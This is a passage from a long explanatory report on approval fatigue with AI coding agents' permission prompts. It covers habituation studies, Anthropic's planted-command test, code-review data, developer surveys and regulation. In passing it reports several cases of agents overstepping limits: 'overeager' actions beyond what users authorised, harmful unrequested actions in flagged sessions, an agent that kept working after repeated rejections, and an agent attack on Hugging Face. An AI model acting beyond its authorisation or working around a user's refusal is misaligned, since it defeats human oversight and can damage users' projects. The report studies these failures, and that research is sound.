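Usage logs record that a user clicked "yes", but not whether the user read the command, agreed with it, or just wanted to get back to work. A product team that treats each approval as a preference will conclude from a 97% approval rate that users want the agent to go ahead.

Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking and concluded that most prompts should go. If users approve attentively, the prompts are mostly unnecessary, and if they approve by reflex, the prompts don't protect anyone, so a high approval rate can support a looser default either way. To make the case for keeping prompts, a vendor would have to work out how much damage users prevented by rejecting the remaining 3%, which is much harder than counting approvals.

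A user's choice of setting is also an ambiguous sign of what they want. In its February study, Anthropic suggested that some of the move to automatic approval might reflect users adjusting the product to their "preferences for greater independence". Someone who turns on bypass mode may want an agent with no limits, or may have wanted only half as many prompts and found no setting that offered this.

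#### The comparison with bypass mode

Users who turn off every check raise the average risk, which makes almost any alternative look safe by comparison. Suppose 75% of sessions use manual approval by careful users who miss 10% of dangerous actions, and the other 25% run in bypass mode, which lets all of them through. If the sessions are equally risky, 32.5% of dangerous actions go through overall. An automated reviewer that misses 15% would be a large improvement on that average, but worse than the careful users.

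Whether the new default delivers that improvement depends on who switches. Many bypass users have saved that setting, so a new default doesn't affect them. If all manual users move to the reviewer and all bypass users stay in bypass mode, the share of dangerous actions that go through rises to about 36%. In this example, about 18% of bypass sessions would also have to move to the reviewer to keep that share from rising. This is one reason the one-time prompt that Anthropic showed to people with a saved setting could be useful.

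Anthropic's argument applies to people who approve commands manually as well as to bypass users, because its paid testers missed most dangerous commands even when a prompt appeared. When manual approval is that poor, a competent reviewer would be an improvement for nearly everyone. The comparison with bypass mode matters more in workplaces where people do read the prompts.

### How the causes reinforce each other

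Suppose a developer gets tired of prompts and allows every Python command. The vendor now records fewer prompts and one more user who has opted out of them. It responds by adding a mode with fewer prompts, and eventually makes that mode the default. The developer can now leave the agent alone for hours and starts giving it bigger jobs. Each remaining prompt can then hold up far more work, so the developer has a stronger reason to get rid of those too. Rival vendors see customers leaving agents to run overnight and want to offer the same.

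There is good evidence for the early steps in this loop. Users widened their permissions, and in August Anthropic cited the approval rate, the allow-rules and the bypass sessions when it argued for changing the default. The evidence for the step to bigger jobs is mostly testimony, such as Zhou's remark that only auto mode makes his overnight runs possible. Nobody has shown that people with longer-running agents then remove the remaining checks. The loop might stop there, because a developer may have no reason to turn off automated review if it interrupts rarely enough.

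Auto mode also reverses some of the earlier loosening. It sets aside rules that allow every Python command, so the developer in this example gets more checking after switching to it. A user who switches from bypass mode, which has almost no checks, gains a reviewer.

The people in the February study started by approving actions one at a time, and anything they learned about the agent's mistakes came partly from those prompts. Someone who joined Pro in September started with an agent that had roughly as much freedom as earlier users had gradually given it over hundreds of sessions. If users need experience to monitor an agent effectively, these newer users will have to get it some other way.

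### What holds permissions back

Administrators can break the loop within their own organisations. In Claude Code they can fix the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. They can also use these controls to loosen permissions, as Garner Health did when it gave all 550 of its employees auto mode. Companies also add limits that don't depend on the mode. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a layer that inspects them. These limits let a company accept a looser mode at less risk, so they do more to restrain the agent than to slow the decline in prompts.

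Incidents can also make vendors more cautious, at least for a while. When Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on September 14, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called a July attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face "a warning shot". According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Human control would therefore take priority over completing a task.

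That is the opposite of the priority that wears down prompts, but the code's reach is limited. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and planned to use it in training only afterwards. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) described it as a guide to development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) pointed out that it binds Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. One of Microsoft's own models is built into GitHub Copilot, so the code could affect coding agents. But it governs how a model behaves, not when the software asks for confirmation, so a model could follow it fully in a session where the user had turned off every prompt.

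*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

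These duties don't apply yet. For the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment now in force moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives August 2, 2028. An agent that only helps a developer write ordinary software probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be.

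Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a vendor could argue that good monitoring and a stop button are enough. Anthropic made a similar argument to policymakers in February, warning that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer prompts, but the 13.6% catch rate it published six months later supports the point.

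The rule on automation bias is harder to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor could warn users that they tend to approve permission prompts too readily, and then show them a hundred nearly identical prompts a day while they're trying to finish something else.

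## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Habituation is the decline in attention to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Users are likely to habituate to an agent's permission prompts, because the prompts appear many times a day in the same format and approving them almost never leads to anything bad. Most of the evidence predates coding agents and comes from studies of warnings in browsers, phones and Windows.

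### From a decision to a reflex

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how people stop reading repeated warnings. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning is similar enough, the person relies on the model and gives the warning less attention. This happens without awareness, so resolving to be careful may not prevent it.

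Habituation also happens fast. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021), describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

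Some of that drop is just efficiency, since nobody needs to read the same message three times. It becomes a problem when the content changes but the appearance doesn't. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before the researchers changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An agent's prompts are similar, because the frame and buttons stay the same while the command changes from running a test to deleting a database.

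Users also develop a habit of approving prompts. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation, which is a loss of attention, from habit, which is a learned action that a cue sets off automatically. For someone using an agent, the cue is the prompt, the action is pressing Enter, and the reward is that work resumes. In 2007, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón put a warning's buttons in random positions, and users ignored the message less often in risky situations. The researchers credited reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also interrupt a practised click.

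The response can then spread to prompts the person has never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Some participants got a security warning after the first picture, before seeing any score boxes. Others got it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14.

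One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score box. The study's statistical model implies that about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after the score boxes. Acceptance of a request to install a browser extension, which also resembled the score box, rose less, and the rise was barely statistically significant. Acceptance did not clearly change for two dialogs that looked quite different, one for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet containing macros. The four warnings also asked for different things, so appearance may not explain the whole difference. But *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which a distinct look or a different way of responding reduced the carry-over.

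A developer who has approved a hundred harmless file reads may therefore treat the agent's first database command as one more of them.

### Attention over days and weeks

Laboratory sessions fit many warnings into an hour, so Vance and colleagues also followed people for longer. They scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed colour, gained a symbol, jiggled or zoomed in.

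People paid less attention to repeated warnings as each day went on and over the week. Their eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Warnings that changed held attention better throughout.

Participants risked nothing in the scanner, so the researchers ran a second experiment to measure behaviour. They asked students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, from an app store they secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The instructions ruled out four of them: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these four, and the researchers told them they could lose their course credit if they approved too many dangerous apps.

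The 102 students in the analysis rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

These students had an easier task than someone supervising an agent. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, over a third of the warnings were risky, and they knew which four phrases to look for. They still ended up accepting almost half of the risky apps. Developers see far more prompts, a far smaller share of them are dangerous, and the danger may be hidden in a long shell command.

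The changing design, which had 16 variations, slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and nobody knows how well it would work after three months. A developer who saw 25 prompts an hour could see every variation in less than an hour, so the novelty would probably wear off much sooner.

The rejection rate may also have fallen because no student suffered any harm from installing a risky app, so students may have concluded that the warnings were empty. The researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. They point out that the group with changing warnings had the same harmless experience yet stayed more careful, which is a good reason to think habituation played a part. Crying wolf may still have been a second cause, and that group may have been more careful because some of the animated versions looked more serious.

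### Other reasons for a careless yes

The industry's term "approval fatigue" covers several problems that need different remedies.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would help |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Habituation | The user barely looks, because the prompt resembles earlier ones | Fewer repeats, and a distinct look for serious requests |
| Fatigue | The user is tired and judges everything less well | Rest and shorter sessions |
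| Misplaced trust | The user reads the prompt but assumes the agent is right | Evidence of when the agent fails |
| Not understanding | The user reads the prompt but can't tell what the command will do | A plain account of its effects |

The Batman experiment tested for fatigue by showing some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security warning. If 14 score boxes had tired people out or made them generally careless, they should have dismissed the duck faster after the boxes than at the start. Vance and colleagues found no significant difference, but the task took only about five minutes, so it can't show what happens at the end of a working day. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described both clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

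People can read a prompt carefully and still approve it because they trust the agent too much, and making the prompt jiggle won't help them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Trust and habituation are also hard to tell apart by observing behavior. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, and either could be the cause.

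Even an alert and sceptical reader could misjudge some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Android had a similar problem in 2012, when it listed an app's permissions as the user installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Few people paid attention to the permissions or understood them. In a talk, co-author Egelman (2012) reported that 17.5% of survey respondents said they looked at permissions, and 17% of the laboratory participants did so while installing an app. Another 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

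This study observed each person only once, so it can't distinguish users who had stopped noticing the permissions from those who had never noticed them. People still often cite it as evidence of habituation. A brighter screen might have caught the attention of some of the 42%, but it wouldn't have helped anyone understand what the permissions meant.

### Browser warnings that people obey

In the largest study, *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that users paid much more attention to warnings than laboratory work had suggested. They used anonymised reports from Firefox and Chrome to record what people did after more than 25 million real warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

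| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a scam (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

About 77% to 93% of people turned back at the malware and phishing warnings. Because these warnings were almost always correct, that share is close to the rate at which people avoided real threats. The warnings also filled the whole page and recommended leaving, whereas an agent's prompt usually presents approval as the normal answer.

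Identity warnings are much less reliable. The browser shows one when it can't validate a website's certificate, a digital document that proves who runs the site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set something up badly. People who keep getting false alarms have good reason to click through the warnings.

That doesn't explain why Chrome users clicked through identity warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much, because 84% of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. Chrome's malware warning also took more clicks than Firefox's, yet people bypassed it more often. The two browsers' warnings also differed in wording and pictures. Chrome blocked access outright to some important sites with bad certificates, so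 its figures left out many warnings that people might have obeyed. The researchers estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Firefox also remembered exceptions. Suppose someone turns back once from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Chrome warns them on every visit, so their click-through rate is 90%. Firefox warns them only once about each site, so their rate is 50% for the same behavior. Allow-rules can distort an agent's approval rate in the same way, because each one removes repeated easy approvals from the count.

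In Chrome, people clicked through the most common identity error most often and fastest. An untrusted certificate issuer caused 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those, half within 2.7 seconds. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would a correct belief that the common error is usually harmless. The researchers reported totals across all users, which can't show whether individuals paid less attention over time.

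### How Microsoft thinned out its own prompts

Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, had a feature called User Account Control that asked for confirmation whenever a program tried to make a change that required administrator rights. Microsoft's 2008 post *User Account Control* described it as "one of the most controversial features in Windows Vista" and raised the question of whether everyone just clicked "continue".

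Windows' own components produced about 40% of UAC prompts before an update reduced them, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). The number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 at Vista's launch to 168,149 in August 2008.

Microsoft then loosened the default. Its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that Windows 7 would prompt users when a program tried to change the computer, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists other tasks that no longer needed confirmation, such as installing updates from Microsoft and pairing a Bluetooth device. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports that an executive cited users' "click fatigue" as a reason for the cutback.

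The 29% in that headline was Microsoft's forecast, and it's a modest cut. Someone who had seen ten prompts a day would still see about seven, more than the students in the app-store experiment saw while their attention was falling sharply. Microsoft's figures count prompts, which is a fair measure of annoyance but doesn't show whether people read the remaining ones any better.

Many of the prompts in Microsoft's Vista came from badly designed software, and fixing that software removed the prompts without giving anything new permission to act. Makers of coding agents have less opportunity to do this, because an agent that has to run a command to do its job can't avoid the request as easily.

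### When ignoring prompts makes sense

Users who ignore warnings may be acting reasonably. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are entirely rational to reject security advice, because the effort of following it far outweighs the direct losses from attacks that it prevents.

The argument also applies to agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gets 200 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds reading each one, or about 33 minutes a day. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, the developer sees one every ten working days, after about five and a half hours of reading. If the damage from a typical dangerous command takes two hours to repair, the developer saves time by approving every prompt unread and repairing the damage.

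The browser figures partly support Herley, since people mostly obeyed the warnings that were almost always right. The app-store experiment fits his account less well. Changing a warning's appearance didn't make it quicker to read or the app less dangerous, so someone weighing the effort of reading against the risk should have responded the same way to both designs, but responses differed by 21 points. Both accounts could be true of the same person, who sensibly decides in the first week that the prompts aren't worth reading and has stopped noticing them by the time one matters.

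The argument is much weaker when a single miss can be catastrophic. Suppose that 99 out of 100 dangerous commands take an hour each to repair and the other takes 2,000 hours. The average is then about 21 hours, nearly four times as long as it takes to read the prompts, so a developer who reads them and catches the dangerous commands saves a lot of time. But at one dangerous command every ten working days, the 2,000-hour repair would take about four years on average to occur, and until then ignoring prompts would seem fine.

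Anyone who relies on averages also assumes that whoever bears the loss can absorb it. A small company that loses its only copy of its customer records can't make up for that with the half-hours its developers saved, and its customers never agreed to the trade.

The developer could also read only some of the prompts. Suppose only 10 of the 200 daily prompts involve deleting, publishing or sending something, and these include all the dangerous ones. Reading those 10 would take less than two minutes a day, or about 17 minutes for each dangerous command. That would be well worth the time, but the developer would have to notice those 10 among 190 others that look the same.

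## What human approval of agents' actions catches

Anthropic published approval rates for Claude Code of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, which suggests that the share of prompts users rejected fell by more than half in five months. Users seem to have become more careless.

The two figures can't establish a trend. Anthropic gave no method for either one, and a change in which users were counted could account for the whole difference. Suppose heavy users approve 98% of their prompts and newcomers approve 88%. If each group answers half of all prompts, the overall approval rate is 93%. If heavy users later answer 90% of the prompts, the rate rises to 97%, although nobody has become less careful.

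The prompts were also changing. Users kept adding allow-rules, which should have lowered the approval rate by removing easy approvals. In June, Claude Code began asking for approval of some file edits that it used to allow automatically. A more competent agent would raise the approval rate, because users would have less to reject. The published figures don't separate these effects.

Even a consistently measured approval rate would be a very weak measure of users' attention, because dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 30 in 1,000, as they did in August. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, only about one rejection in 220 stops a dangerous action.

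The lower approval rate for plans, 61%, is also inconclusive, because users see a plan before the work starts, when changing direction is easy, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work already under way.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

To measure attention, researchers need prompts with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers understood it to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

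Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. In total, 143 testers rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance would move that figure by about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers had approved 800 of those. Auto mode allowed 6 commands that testers had rejected.

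| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, having a person approve whatever the reviewer let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognise too.

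Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Research on habituation predicts this decline. A developer who answers 100 prompts in one sitting would answer half of them in the range where testers rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands.

The decline is weaker evidence than the overall rate, though. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares people tested early with different people tested late. Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose when each tester would see the command. If the timing was random and nearly everyone stayed to the end, the decline is good evidence that repetition makes people less careful. If the late group was mainly people who clicked fast enough to get through 50 prompts, some of them may have been careless from the start.

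Repetition within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even at the beginning. The students in the app-store experiment did far better at the start, but they knew which permissions to look for, and nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, and others may not have understood the commands. Anthropic doesn't say how much programming experience they had.

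### Whether 13.6% applies to real work

Anthropic had a stake in the result, since it used the study to justify its new default. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was. It also leaves out how often testers and auto mode rejected safe commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on the published measure.

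None of this makes the count of 143 out of 1,053 wrong. The commercial interest matters more for what Anthropic chose to compare. The study compared auto mode with the existing prompt, answered by people with no particular reason to worry. It didn't test a prompt that explained the command's effects or one that appeared only for serious actions.

The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to complete a task. Developers also know which folders matter in a familiar project and may question a command that an outsider would approve. On the other hand, people often behave better when they know someone is evaluating them, and developers who have used an agent for months have seen thousands of prompts, far more than any tester saw in a session.

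Some of these influences raise the catch rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. The share of dangerous commands caught in real projects could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Yan had people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and those who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of the ones that overstepped the user's request. A catch rate of about 60% is still poor, but it is far above 13.6%, so the task and the setting make a large difference.

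Because each person saw only one planted command, the study also can't show whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a team could find its careful readers and give them the important approvals. In the second, there would be no such readers to find, but two independent approvers would together catch about 25% of dangerous commands. Planting several commands per person would show which case is closer to the truth.

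Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

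This comparison covers real projects, unlike the planted-command study, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. The early users of auto mode may have differed from manual users in their work and their caution. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag sessions in which the agent attempted something dangerous, auto mode sessions in which the reviewer blocked the attempt would count as flagged but harmless, which would lower the 2.4%. Manual sessions in which the user rejected the command would lower the 6.3% in the same way. The gap is consistent with people missing more than the reviewer does, but neither percentage measures how often dangerous actions are caught.

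People do stop some real mistakes. Anthropic's first tests of auto mode used 52 overeager actions (steps beyond what the user had authorised) from its own employees' sessions. Some were included because an employee had rejected them at the prompt. Anthropic conceded at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study is consistent with this, but suggests that such people are uncommon, at least among paid testers.

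A rejection also doesn't always end the danger. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and after a while the agent stopped asking and kept working. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had respected the limit. The planted-command study counts each rejection as a catch because nothing happened after the click. In real work, some of those catches would only delay the action or change its form.

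### Reviewers who see more and more agent code

People also approve agents' work later, when they review a pull request before its changes enter a project. The reviewer has a complete list of changes and can return to it later, so conditions for review are much better than at a permission prompt. *Habituation at the Gate* examined whether reviewers stay careful as they see more of agents' code.

The study used public records from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It followed 400 people who each reviewed ten or more pull requests from coding agents, totaling 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Most of the agents were GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, and Claude Code accounted for less than 2% of the reviews. The researchers sorted the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups.

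| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the study, the approval rate rose by 14.5 points. The rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the first half of each reviewer's record was compared with the second half. The two results are compatible because averaging over halves hides the extremes. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

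These approval rates are far below those for permission prompts, partly because GitHub reviewers can also comment without approving the code or requesting changes. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of reviews in the first group to 52% in the last, which accounts for more than half of the rise in approvals.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer line comments per review, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time the request spent in a queue, and the researchers think a growing backlog is a more likely cause of the increase than slower, more careful reading. They conclude that the overall pattern fits reflexive habituation better than a reasonable increase in trust.

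The fall in comments is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about. If the agents' code had improved, approvals would have risen and comments would have fallen, most of all among the reviewers whose agents had improved most. Inattention would produce the same correlation. The study didn't directly measure code quality, and the agents all received updates during 2025.

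The researchers tried to rule out other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more just because they had less to check. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But better agent code could also explain why approval rose only for agents. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, so improvement in a single product probably doesn't explain the rise, but improvement across the industry might.

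Their best argument is that if better code were the cause, approval should track the date, because everyone would get the improved agents at around the same time. In the study's statistical models, approval instead tracked the number of reviews a person had already done, and the date added little. However, the two are hard to separate, because a reviewer's experience increases with the date and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. Teams may also learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the code would improve with a team's experience even if the agent stayed the same.

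Reviewers approved more and wrote less, but whether they also missed more bugs is unknown. Tracing bugs in the approved code would help answer this. If later approvals let through more bugs per pull request than earlier ones, better code is unlikely to explain the extra approvals.

### What developers report about their own care

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers.

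The 61% may overstate the problem, because it includes developers who let the agent go online without checking but read every request to delete something. For any single kind of action, the share was much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. The researchers acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible. The six-point gap between the two groups is also too uncertain to show that careful code reviewers are no better at checking actions, and the data are compatible with their being substantially better.

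Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A permission prompt for a shell command usually shows only what will run, so the user has to work out what will change.

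Developers who knew about the dangers of agents reported reviewing their actions less carefully. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and get more prompts. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less careful approval for six of the seven kinds of action.

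This result doesn't establish that warnings make people careless. The survey was conducted at one point in time, so it can't show whether developers heard about the incidents before or after they formed their habits. Careless approval could also lead to incidents that the developer then knows about. Only 46 respondents knew of no incidents, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The result is still evidence against the idea that telling developers about past accidents will be enough to make them read prompts.

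*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

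About 70% of respondents said that, in general, they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Some may track which permissions are active without reading every prompt. Others may just think of themselves as attentive.

The survey also found that 76.6% of respondents say they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This seems to conflict with the planted-command study, in which more than 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The respondents may well be more careful with their own files. They could also check such requests carefully when they notice them, and still approve a deletion they didn't notice among routine requests.

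Both surveys relied on volunteers, and neither represents developers in general. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously quickly. People may also underreport habits that make them look careless, so the true shares could be higher. Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for later studies to test, that developers review less closely as requests accumulate. The planted-command study supports this, though its early and late results come from different people.

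### Reading the argument and still going along

A person can also pay full attention to an agent and still provide little independent judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (late October 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme was helping members of a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The work took about an hour.

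Each analyst had to make four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the agent was also told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

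The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had made no difference. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, also reports that a fifth coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation, but this preference had no clear effect. The four earlier preferences did, and they alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysis of final recommendations was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

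The second finding may matter more than the first for permission prompts. An analyst who resisted the agent's advice on the recommendation could still reach the conclusion that its earlier advice had made likely. Similarly, someone who checks only an agent's last command is judging a step whose purpose and target the agent may have chosen much earlier.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because none of the options was wrong. Following a capable assistant is often reasonable when the options are close, and the same analysts might have objected to a dangerous command. The sample is small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anthropic has mixed interests in the result, which is uncomfortable for a company that sells the agent but fits its argument that human approval is a weak safeguard.

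The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about surveys. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI does not fully capture its influence. If so, developers who say they review an agent's actions carefully may be right about their effort but overestimate how independent their decisions are.

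Critics who don't sell a coding agent also doubt that having a person present gives much protection. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no catch rate of its own, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that vendors leave nearly all the work of oversight to users without giving them the means to do it, and that long use of automation erodes the skills involved. They want developers to design agents around what an overseer needs, which is the opposite of Anthropic's remedy. The 13.6% figure is compatible with either remedy, because it shows that the existing prompt works badly but not how much a better one would catch.

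### Which claims rest on measurement

Discussions of approval fatigue often combine recorded behaviour, people's descriptions of themselves and guesses about causes. The table separates them for the main claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt | Usage figures from Anthropic | Measured, but without a published method |
| People miss most clearly dangerous commands in a test environment | 1,053 paid testers | Measured |
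| A person misses more of them as prompts accumulate | Different testers, early and late in sessions | Inferred from a measured difference between groups |
| Reviewers approve more agent code as they gain experience | GitHub records in *Habituation at the Gate* | Measured |
| They do so because they look less closely | Fewer comments per review | Inferred, and better code could be the cause |
| Many careful code reviewers approve some actions without close review | Survey by Wu and colleagues | Self-reported |
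| A third of practitioners have become less careful with prompts | Survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* | Self-reported |
| Developers miss most dangerous commands in their own projects | The testers' results, with some support from flagged sessions | Inferred |

The last claim matters most for choosing a default, and it would be fairly easy to test. The planted-command study changed only the text of a prompt, so an employer could run the same test during its developers' normal work without putting anything at risk. Planting a few commands per person over several months would measure how often developers catch them when working on code they care about. The employer would also have to count the safe commands developers rejected, since those who know a test is coming could score well by refusing anything unfamiliar.

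## Why agents act before they have the information they need

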